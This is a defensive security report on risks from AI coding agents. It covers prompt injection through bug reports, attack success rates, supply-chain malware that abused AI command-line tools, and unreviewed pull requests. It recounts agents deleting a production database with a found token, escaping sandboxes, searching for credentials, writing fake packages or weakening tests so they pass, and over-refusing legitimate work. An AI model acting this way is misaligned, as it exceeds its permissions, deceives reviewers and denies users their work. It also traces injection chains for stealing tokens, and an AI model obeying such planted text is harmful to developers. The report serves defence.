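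Zhong and colleagues propose making mistakes reversible as well. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and shows the agent what each command did. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. YoloFS can't undo a leaked password or a change on somebody else's server.

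### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent nearly ruined PocketOS, a small American company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, by deleting its production database from another company's server. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and no attacker was involved.

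According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in staging, the company's test environment, when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. With a single request to Railway, the agent deleted the production data, apparently along with the backups stored in the same volume. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy, and on a Saturday morning rental firms couldn't see the bookings of customers waiting at the counter.

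Railway's account matches Crane's on the main points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirmed that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that Railway's programming interface carried out such deletions immediately, although users had 48 hours to undo deletions made on its website. Railway later recovered the data and gave the interface the same 48-hour delay. The two accounts differ on why a token for managing domains could also delete a database. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

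Crane emphasized the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. A model writes such a text afterwards, in reply to a question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The confession is consistent with Crane's statement that the project had explicit safety rules, which evidently didn't stop the agent.

Only some of the controls described so far could have prevented the deletion. A filter against `rm` would have missed the command, which used `curl`, a common tool for sending web requests. A limit on where the agent could write files wouldn't have protected a database on another company's computers. A list of permitted network destinations would have blocked the request if it left out Railway, but a developer who deploys through Railway might well have included it. A token that could only manage domains would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent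 tried.

### Limiting credentials

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, recommends in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* short-lived credentials that cover only the current task, and tells developers to keep production credentials and deployment keys out of an agent's reach. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, treats how long a credential lasts and whether the agent ever holds it as separate decisions in an interview for *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026).

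A short-lived token expires after minutes or hours, so a leaked copy soon becomes useless. Thakker warns that expiry achieves little if the token is stored with a refresh token, which can obtain new ones. Expiry also doesn't prevent accidents. An agent can delete a database in nine seconds, so even a five-minute token lasts long enough unless its permissions exclude deletion.

The other decision leads to a credential proxy. The agent sends its request without a key, and a program outside the sandbox adds the key on the way out, so the agent never has a key to leak or misplace. Cloudflare offers this for its sandboxes, and Anthropic's cloud sessions similarly keep the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine. But a proxy that adds a powerful key to any request would have passed along the PocketOS deletion request, so it still needs limits on what each agent may request. For infrastructure,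 Thakker would let an agent propose changes but apply them only after the same review a colleague's changes would get.

Anthropic's engineers have seen models escape a sandbox to finish a task and, after a failed login, search configuration files for other tokens. This is a good reason to keep powerful credentials off the machine altogether, since an agent may ignore an instruction not to use them.

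### Careful reviewers, unread commands

In 2024, ANSSI and the BSI asked developers to check the source code that an assistant generated. In Wu and colleagues' survey, about half of the developers carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated. Of these, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. But developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of changes, reviewed some risky actions more closely, including destructive commands. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

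The code review that the 2024 guidance relied on therefore fails as a safeguard for commands. The booking company's developer can understand every line of the morning's pull request and rightly approve it without knowing which commands the agent ran overnight.

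## Reading untrusted repository content

The booking company's agent ran commands overnight that depended partly on text nobody at the company had written. It started from a stranger's bug report, which went in full into the same prompt as the developer's request. If the stranger had slipped in instructions, the agent might have followed them. ANSSI and the BSI described this attack, indirect prompt injection, in 2024, when its usual result was a bad suggestion.

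### Why models confuse data with instructions

Programmers have solved a similar problem in database software. Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, the visitor can type SQL that the database will execute. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so the database always treats the input as a value to store or look up.

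Language models have no second channel of this kind. David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes this point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published on 8 December 2025. A model receives one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next one. The role labels that a harness attaches to messages are just more input. Training makes the model more likely to respect them, but nothing forces it to. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

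The post compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its access. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage instead.

Coding makes the problem harder because a good bug report contains instructions. It may list commands that reproduce the fault or explain how the program should behave, and the agent is supposed to act on both. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a small game bot whose owner has a coding agent implement users' feature requests. One user submitted a request that looked to the agent like any other specification, but it asked for a new command that would also secretly award that user a million points, and it suggested ways to hide this from reviewers.

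### How strangers' text reaches an agent

A bug report is only the most obvious route:

| Channel | Who may have written the text | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Bug reports and the comments below them | Anyone with an account on the code host | At the start of a task, or when sorting new reports |
| Code comments | Past contributors, or the authors of copied code | While searching the code |
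| Documentation | The maintainers of the project or of a library it uses | When working out how to install or use something |
| Agent instruction files | Whoever published the template that the developer copied | Usually at the start, as standing instructions |
| Tool descriptions | The makers of outside tools connected to the agent | When the harness lists the available tools |
| Web pages | Anyone | When looking up an error message, for example |
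| Test output | The authors of any code that the tests execute | After the test command finishes |

A developer who reads a bug report before assigning it to an agent can still miss an attack hidden in an HTML comment, which is an annotation in a page's raw text. GitHub doesn't display these comments, but most agents receive the raw text. Underhill (2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text in Microsoft's Azure DevOps could also steer an agent into accessing sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

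Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million GitHub issues (bug reports and similar requests), pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at AI systems. They found 2,281 items, two thirds of which came from projects coordinating their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. The attackers had chosen their targets with some care:

- 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts new bug reports.
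- 19 appeared in repositories belonging to six large technology organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- 9 named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so their writers had evidently studied how the project used it.

The most common aim, in 19 cases, was to steal passwords or access tokens. As of 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, including some in reports that maintainers had closed.

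The true number of injections on GitHub must be higher, since the researchers left out any written in plain view or placed in code or instruction files. But security researchers may have planted some of the 43 as tests, since six sent data to services they often use to prove that an attack works.

### From hostile text to a stolen token

In July 2026, somebody filed a report with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, about a crash involving access keys with special characters. A hidden comment in the report addressed the project's own AI agent for spotting duplicate reports. Nakibly and Babo recorded the attempt but not whether it worked. An attack of this type has to get through several steps:

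1. The attacker puts instructions where the agent will read them, usually behind a believable report. The hidden comment in the Gemini CLI report posed as a maintenance notice.
2. The harness fetches the raw text and adds it to the prompt.
3. The model takes the instructions as part of its job and returns a tool call that serves the attacker. The Gemini CLI attacker wanted a command that would copy the agent's GitHub access token.
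4. The harness executes the call with the agent's permissions.
5. The data leaves through a web request, a public comment, a log or a commit. The attacker in this case tried to put the token where a later step in the automated job might publish it.
6. The agent finishes its ordinary task and reports success, which gives nobody a reason to look further.

A theft like this requires the agent to have access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a channel to the outside at the same time. Security engineers often call this combination the "lethal trifecta". Without private data, the agent has nothing to leak, without an outside channel it can't send the data anywhere, and if it reads only trusted text, an outsider can't instruct it.

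In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious public bug report could make an agent leak private repositories through GitHub's connector for AI tools alone. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of such attacks, attributes this partly to the connector's access token, which gave access to every repository it covered without requiring confirmation for each file.

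The booking company's repository is public, so the agent could leak data such as a password through its pull request, even with internet access turned off. An attacker who wants to delete files or plant a backdoor doesn't need to get any data out.

In 2024, this attack would normally have failed before anything ran. A developer who copied the report from GitHub's page into a chat window would not have copied the hidden comment, because the page doesn't display it. If the hostile text had reached the assistant some other way, such as through a plug-in, the assistant would probably have shown a harmful command, which the developer could decline to run. The main exception was the image-loading attack that ANSSI and the BSI described.

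### How often the attacks work

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, tested agents when background agents were new. They wrote 314 malicious instructions and hid them in rule files, which contain coding conventions that developers often download from strangers. They then asked two editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, to tidy up a project according to those rules, with automatic approval switched on. The table gives the results for one TypeScript project:

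| Editor and model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Cursor, choosing the model itself | 83.4% |
| Cursor with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot with Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The test design favoured the attacker, since agents are supposed to follow rule files and the user had told them to. But in a smaller test of 20 attacks, at least 15 succeeded even when the user's request didn't mention the rules. The attacker's wording had more influence, as at most one attack succeeded when the researchers removed most of the framing that made the malicious command look like a required step.

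*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition among human attackers, who could adapt their attacks. The security company Gray Swan ran it with the British and American government AI institutes and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, 15 of which involved coding. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. Across all scenarios, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

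Participants saw the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know that much, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But these are rates per attempt, and participants eventually broke every model.

The agent's task also makes a large difference. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran Codex 1,920 times with GPT-5.4 in 20 poisoned repositories and checked whether a planted secret reached a server standing in for the attacker's. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests and 8.6% when the user asked for a bug fix. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were also most vulnerable when running tests. The repositories contained malicious code rather than natural-language instructions, so this wasn't strictly prompt injection, but the agent faced a similar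 decision about whether to trust what it found. Security rules in the prompt made the agent warn users more often but didn't significantly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run.

More recent models resist worded instructions much better. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models, with simulated tools and one response each. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never complied. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied at least partly with eight attacks (19%). Companies tend to choose small models for jobs that run on every new bug report, so the weakest model may well read the most text from strangers.

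Anthropic's own tests suggest the same improvement. According to Digital Applied (2026), attacks that adapted to the model's defences succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection evaluation it covers. These figures and the 2025 rates come from different attacks, so comparing them doesn't show precisely how large the improvement is.

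Gray Swan now runs its competition repeatedly, with rounds up to August 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a bug bounty that pays people to attack finished agent products, which are closer to what developers use than a model tested alone.

### Repeated exposure

Even a low success rate adds up if an agent meets many attacks. Suppose each hostile text succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One text fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* texts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

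1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At the 0.41% reported for Fable 5, the result is about 34%.

Here *n* is the number of hostile texts, which are a tiny share of what most agents read. At Nakibly and Babo's average rate, a company whose agent read 1,000 reports a year would have about a 0.03% chance of encountering at least one hidden attack. The average is a poor guide for prominent projects, though, since Gemini CLI alone received four of the 43.

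The formula's assumption that attempts are independent is an idealisation. If the average success rate is 1% because one attack text in 100 always works and the rest never do, sending the same text 100 times still gives only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the probability also changes with the task. In Gray Swan's competition, the average success rate stayed fairly constant as attempts increased, but that average pooled hundreds of people and dozens of scenarios, so it is weak evidence of how one persistent attacker would fare against one agent.

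### Defences

**Training** teaches a model to prioritize the user's instructions over anything in a file that looks like an instruction. It requires nothing from the user and probably accounts for much of the recent improvement. It can also make models overcautious. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 poisoned items, which stopped both the attack and the legitimate work. It still refused six items after the researchers removed the hidden text.

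**Filters** can check what goes into the model or what comes out. When Nakibly and Babo stripped HTML comments from the 43 items, no model complied with any attack. But this also removes the hidden notes that projects write for their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend stripping only the comments that outsiders wrote. Searching for suspicious phrases works badly. Of 123 keyword matches the researchers checked by hand, 116 were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection. David C adds that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

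Claude Code's classifier filters the agent's actions rather than the content it reads. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) points out that withholding command output from the classifier also protects it, since that output could contain instructions aimed at the classifier.

**Separating planning from reading** changes the system's design. The NCSC post cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach. In their design, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted material but has no tools, and ordinary software passes its answers along as data. Hostile text can still make an answer wrong, but it can't add a step to the plan. This works for a request such as "find the date in this email and add it to my calendar", but it suits the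 booking company less well. The developer there essentially asked the agent to do what the bug report said, and the agent couldn't plan the repair before reading the code.

**Limiting the agent** reduces the damage from attacks that succeed, as some will. The options include sandboxing it, narrowing its credentials and withholding tools that the task doesn't need. Nakibly and Babo would let an agent that labels bug reports read the reports and add labels, but wouldn't give it a token that can change code. These limits are more urgent for agents that outsiders can trigger inside a CI pipeline. David C favours safeguards of this kind because ordinary software enforces them, even if an attacker has manipulated the model.

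### The dispute over filtering

Anthropic relies heavily on automated checking. Auto mode, which uses the classifier, was about to become Claude Code's default when Willison (2026) reported a conversation in which Anthropic's Cat Wu said "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Anthropic had some evidence for this. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Opus 5 in auto mode, and none succeeded.

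On 26 August 2026, Johann Rehberger, whose earlier attack on Copilot Chat appears in the Franco-German guidance, published a successful attack on Claude Code. It led the agent to download an archive and run code that loaded a malicious file from it, without the agent detecting this (Willison, 2026). The main version worked in three of five runs, and two configurations of a second version worked in three of five and four of five. Rehberger acknowledged that these samples were too small to give a general success rate.

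The two results are compatible because a skilled researcher looks for a scenario the filter doesn't handle, rather than measuring how well it handles a fixed set. Even for those fixed scenarios, zero successes in 720 independent runs would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level.

The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* documents another failure, in both Claude Code and Codex. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, spread hidden instructions through the source code of an outside library. When a user asked an agent to check the library for security problems, which is a sensible use of an agent, the instructions could make it run the attacker's code on the user's machine. The attack worked against Claude Code in auto mode with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and against Codex in "auto-review" mode with GPT-5.5. It required no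 plug-ins, instruction files or connected tools. The demonstration was a proof of concept and did not target real users.

The NCSC post advises against relying on filters. David C tells readers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and prefers suppliers who can explain how they reduce it. The post also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries and failed calls may reveal early attempts. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, David C suggests the system may be a bad use for a language model.

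The evidence so far supports that position. Filters and training stop most known attacks, which helps a great deal when no attacker is targeting a company specifically. But they are weak protection for an agent that has production passwords while it reads untrusted text, because an attacker needs to find only one gap.

The blog post appeared 14 months after the Franco-German guidance. ANSSI and the BSI had put the responsibility mainly on providers, whereas David C asks whoever builds a system around a model to limit what it can do. But the post is not formal guidance, and its examples are job applications and emails, so a development team would have to work out for itself what the advice means for a coding agent.

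One rule in the post makes that fairly easy. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can read the booking company's public code and propose a change, but can't see its passwords or alter its main branch. An agent with the same access could still fix the time zone bug if the tests don't need the company's real database or secret keys.

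## Installing dependencies without a developer's check

An agent that can't see the company's passwords can still install a stranger's code on its machine, because the time zone fix needs a new package. The agent can choose a package and run `npm install` without a developer looking the package up first.

### What one install command sets off

npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, turns that command into several steps:

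1. It looks up the name in a registry, normally the public one, where anyone with an email address can publish a package under an unused name.
2. It chooses a version. If the agent didn't specify one, npm takes the latest release.
3. It downloads the package's own dependencies, then their dependencies, and so on.
4. It may run install scripts, which packages use for jobs such as compiling code. These scripts start at once, with the agent's permissions.

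When an agent installs one package, it also installs the many others that package depends on. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites earlier research showing that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

The morning's pull request contains a new line in the project's list of dependencies and some changes to the lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, but not the packages' code or any trace of what their scripts did. By the time a reviewer can reject the package, the scripts will have run hours earlier. Even cancelling the install may not help. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) describes a wave of npm attacks in which scripts stole credentials from people who cancelled after the script had started.

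Agents also often spot problems too late. Bagmar and Saraf planted traps in the setup documents of small projects and had nine combinations of harness and model set the projects up. In the tests with misleading package names, the agents installed the wrong package 91 times. In 68 of those runs, they flagged the problem only after the install.

### Invented names

Security researchers call registering a package name that a model has invented "slopsquatting". The 2024 guidance warned that attackers could do this. Attackers can collect such names by querying the models.

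ANSSI and the BSI took their figures from a 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, in which 16 models generated 576,000 code samples containing 2.23 million package references. Of those references, 19.7% were to packages the models had invented. The rate was much lower for commercial models than for open ones, so the average overstates the risk for a company that uses a commercial assistant.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and later checked the names against the live registries:

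| Model or group | Share of package references that were invented |
|---|---|
| Open models, 2024 average | 21.7% |
| Commercial models, 2024 average | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024 | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, an open model | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |

The rate of invented packages has fallen a great deal for leading open models and hardly at all for commercial ones. The newer models may have seen the prompts in training, which would inflate their results, but stronger models have come out since. Small open models still do badly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that one with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of its packages.

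These figures describe models answering from memory, whereas an agent can query the registry. Evidence on agents is limited but encouraging. In a control test by Bagmar and Saraf, a project used the popular package Celery without naming it in its documentation, and all seven models worked out the correct name in every run, though a rarer package would have been a harder test. Attackers can also make risky installs more likely. In *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026), innocent-looking text in skill files, which are reusable instructions for agents, led coding agents to carry out risky installs in 28% to 43% of cases.

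If an agent invents a package name that nobody has registered, npm returns an error and the agent tries something else. But once an attacker has registered the name, the install succeeds and the agent has no error to react to.

Churilov measured how often somebody registers such a name. Of 2,282 names that the models had invented, 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later, and at least one contained malware. If models invent 4% to 5% of the package names they reference, roughly one reference in 2,000 would point to a name registered in that time. This is a rough estimate, since it assumes that common and rare inventions are equally likely to be registered, and some of the registrants were probably researchers or defenders. An attacker could improve those odds by focusing on the 104 names that all five models invented. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted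 malware before the registries removed it.

### A real package turns malicious

The npm package for Nx, a tool for building large codebases, had over 3.5 million weekly downloads when attackers published malicious versions of it, according to The Hacker News (2025). Kurmi (2025) of the security company StepSecurity reported that the versions appeared at about 22:32 UTC on 26 August 2025 and stayed up for just over five hours. That was from about 6:30 p.m. until around midnight in New York, where a coding agent left running that evening could have installed one while its developer was away.

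The malware ran from an install script. It collected login keys, npm tokens and cryptocurrency wallets, then published them in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for AI command-line tools, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and tried to use them for the search. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) explains that the script started these tools with a flag that bypassed their built-in protections. Even a careful developer would therefore have seen no approval prompt. Kurmi called the attack the first documented case of malware using such tools for reconnaissance and theft.

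Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* describes an editor extension that installed the malicious versions automatically, so some victims never typed an install command. It also reports a second wave on 28 August involving GitHub tokens leaked in the first.

Similar attacks continued in October 2026. A release of the tensorlake package carried a worm that steals credentials and can republish infected packages, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). Later that month, the code editor Cursor's extension marketplace offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, as *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports. The copy gathered information about the machine and tried to open a tunnel for remote access (Arghire,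 *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, 2026).

### Old versions with known flaws

Models also reproduce version numbers from their training data, and those numbers go out of date. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two coding agents 60 tasks that required outside packages. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of runs, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%.

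Whether the agents chose outdated versions depended almost entirely on the tools available. None of the 61 runs with npm or PyPI, the main Python registry, produced an outdated version, mostly because the agents used commands that fetch the latest release. All 60 runs with GitHub Actions, a service many projects use for their CI pipelines, produced outdated versions. GitHub Actions has no install command, so the agents wrote version numbers from memory, such as `v4` for a component that had reached version 7.0.1. The booking company's agent would therefore probably install a current time zone package, but it might add an outdated component if it had to edit the CI pipeline.

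An outdated package version isn't necessarily vulnerable. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) looked for known vulnerabilities in 117,062 dependency changes on GitHub. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known flaw 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A patched version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Agents and people may have had different kinds of tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that agents choose worse.

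Agents don't seem to object to installing a vulnerable version that a project already specifies. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, all nine combinations of model and coding tool installed such versions in all 270 runs, although the models could describe the flaws when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code did mention the flaw afterwards in 28 of its 30 runs. A warning after installation is still useful, because a known flaw usually does no harm until an attacker can reach the running software. A developer can catch the flaw in the morning review, especially if the CI pipeline compares each version with a vulnerability database.

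### What each control catches

ANSSI and the BSI suggested lists of permitted packages and a software bill of materials. Companies have several other options:

| Control | Invented name that an attacker registered | Malicious release of a real package | Old version with known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved package list | Blocks it | Blocks it only if the list specifies versions | Blocks it only if the list specifies versions |
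| Private registry holding vetted copies | Blocks it | Blocks it unless somebody copies the bad release | Depends on how often the company updates its copies |
| Lockfile | Doesn't help with a new package | Protects packages already in the project | Keeps the old version in place |
| Waiting period for new releases | Blocks it while the package is new | Blocks it if the registry removes it in time | Doesn't help, and delays fixes |
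| Disabled install scripts | Stops the script but not the package's other code | Stops the script but not the package's other code | Doesn't help |
| Bill of materials | Helps to find it later | Helps to find it later | Helps to find it later |

An **approved package list** works well overnight if the booking company has already approved a time zone package. If it hasn't, the agent may write a crude substitute that passes the two failing tests but gets daylight saving time wrong. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents on projects that required a package they couldn't obtain. One agent wrote a fake replacement and passed the tests in all 16 runs without a rule against this, and in 15 of 24 runs with a rule in its prompt. In a simpler agent that Matter built, a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem prevented fake replacements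 in all 16 runs. A blocked package should therefore lead to a note for the developer, even if the bug has to wait another day.

A **private registry** helps only if the agent can't install packages from anywhere else. Agents are poor at judging where a package comes from. When Bagmar and Saraf's documents pointed to an untrusted registry, only Opus 4.8 in Claude Code refused it every time, whether its address was local or external. The same model in GitHub's Copilot CLI caught the local one in only nine of 30 runs. The booking company would do better to set its sandbox to allow package downloads only from its own registry.

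The **lockfile** keeps the project's existing packages at the versions it records, so the project doesn't automatically pick up a bad new release. The time zone package has no entry until the agent creates one by installing it. OWASP recommends a CI check that flags unexpected lockfile changes, which would at least draw the reviewer's attention to the new entry.

A **waiting period** of even one day would have kept out the malicious versions of Nx and those from the 2026 LiteLLM compromise that Bagmar and Saraf cite. People downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions over 119,000 times in under three hours. But waiting conflicts with the advice to stay up to date. Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, blocks any declaration that excludes the latest release, which may be the malicious one on the day of a compromise. A week-old version of the time zone package would do, but the company would need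 an exception for urgent security fixes, preferably one that a person approves.

**Disabling install scripts** would have stopped the Nx malware from starting during the install. It is weaker against packages that hide malicious code in their ordinary functions. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package that avoided install scripts in this way and had millions of recorded downloads. The booking company's agent runs tests that load the package soon after the install, so disabling install scripts might delay such an attack by only a few minutes.

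A bill of materials may miss packages that the agent installed, tried and removed before opening the pull request. To find such packages, the company needs to keep a log of the agent's install commands outside the virtual machine.

### Who checks plausibility at night?

When a coding agent runs unattended, nobody follows the 2024 advice to check an unknown library's age, popularity and activity before the agent installs it. The developer can check the time zone package in the morning, but can hardly check all of that package's dependencies.

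The agent could do the developer's check itself, since registries publish most of the information needed. Agents already look up versions. In Sharma and colleagues' study, Opus 5.5 queried the main registry for Java packages before writing the project file in 24 of 30 runs. But agents don't reliably use such lookups to judge whether a package is the right one. Bagmar and Saraf tested names such as `azurecore`, a plausible misspelling of `azure-core`. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught the wrong name in all 30 runs, while Cursor's agent installed the wrong package in 28 of 30. Instructions help with the risks they mention. A prompt about untrusted sources raised detection of a hidden registry from 0% to 93% but had no effect on vulnerable versions, which needed a separate prompt.

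It is safer to have an ordinary program check packages before every install. Bagmar and Saraf wrote one of about 400 lines for Claude Code. It checks whether a package exists, how old it is, whether its name resembles a better-known one, where it comes from and whether the version has known flaws. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks it targeted. It missed one in which an error message told the agent to install an unrelated package, but every model had refused to do so without the program's help. The researchers had designed the program with these attacks in mind. It also checks only `pip install` commands, so it would miss packages installed another way.

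Checking only that a package exists would be too weak, because half of the names that small local models invented in *Names Can Hurt* (2026) already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. The agent also has to accept the program's result. In 11 of DeepSeek's runs with YUL, the model treated the tool's corrections as a possible prompt injection, partly because they named versions newer than its training data. In two of those runs, it never adopted the correction.

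Following the 2024 advice from ANSSI and the BSI would not have stopped the Nx attack, whether a person or a program did the checking. The package was old, popular and actively maintained, so it would have passed every plausibility test the two agencies listed.

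## Opening pull requests unattended

Once the tests pass, the booking company's agent pushes its branch to GitHub and opens a pull request. Until then, a bad command or package could damage only the virtual machine and whatever the agent's credentials could access. The pull request starts work on systems the whole company shares, while the developer who assigned the task is still at home.

### From branch to merge

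A typical pull request goes through these steps:

1. It appears under an account. GitHub's cloud agent has a bot account of its own. An agent on a developer's laptop usually pushes with the developer's login, and GitHub then names the developer as the author.
2. It triggers the CI pipeline, which at some companies also deploys a preview copy.
3. The pipeline's jobs receive any secrets they need, such as a database password or a key for the cloud account.
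4. A person or another AI system reviews the change.
5. Somebody with permission merges it, or GitHub does so automatically once it has the required approvals and test results. Many companies deploy whatever reaches the main branch.

The pipeline usually runs before the review. GitHub normally withholds secrets when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a repository, but the agent's branch is inside the company's repository, so its jobs can get the same secrets as an employee's. An agent misled by the stranger's bug report could therefore add a line to a build script, and the pipeline would run that line with the company's secrets, without the agent having to escape from its virtual machine. GitHub blocks this route for its own agent by holding back the pipeline until a person approves the run. If a company's agent pushes under a developer's login, the pipeline runs without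 that approval, because the push looks like an employee's.

The morning review is the first time a person sees the work. According to OWASP, the most common failure in reviewing coding agents' work is missing edits outside the requested scope, because reviewers look for the change they expected and overlook an altered lockfile or pipeline setting. Agents also sometimes get tests to pass by deleting or weakening them. Two tests failed during the booking company's run, so the developer should check whether the agent corrected the dates or changed what the tests expect. If the main branch deploys automatically, this may also be the last review before customers use the code.

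### Agents that outsiders can start

Some projects run an agent as a job in the CI pipeline, for example to label new bug reports, look for duplicates, or review proposed changes. An event starts the job, so a stranger can launch the agent at any hour by filing a report for it to read. The booking company's developer at least picked the report and could have read it first.

A bug report triggers the company's own job, with whatever secrets the company gave it, so GitHub's rule about outsiders' changes doesn't help here. An attacker can choose when to attack, try again with different wording and often read the agent's public reply to see what went wrong. This probably explains why more than half of the hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found addressed a particular project's agent.

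OWASP recommends keeping production secrets away from such agents, logging what they do, and requiring approval before they push commits or alter the pipeline. The choice of token also affects how much an attacker can gain. According to the newsletter Main Branch, developers who ran Copilot's command-line agent in a pipeline used to store a personal access token for it, but can now use the job's built-in token. A personal token may give access to everything its owner can reach, whereas the built-in one covers a single repository and expires with the job. An attacker could still use the built-in token to damage that repository if the job grants it write permission.

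### How much review the changes get

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer doubled after ten months, and by then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

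| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers still approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. The typical reviewer gave twice as many of these silent approvals as before and still commented on only about three changes a month, though a reviewer can read a change carefully and have no comment. Late in the study, the company also began to accept some changes based on AI review and automatic approval. AI-written changes were no less likely than others to get a human review, so the decline in human review also affected code that people wrote.

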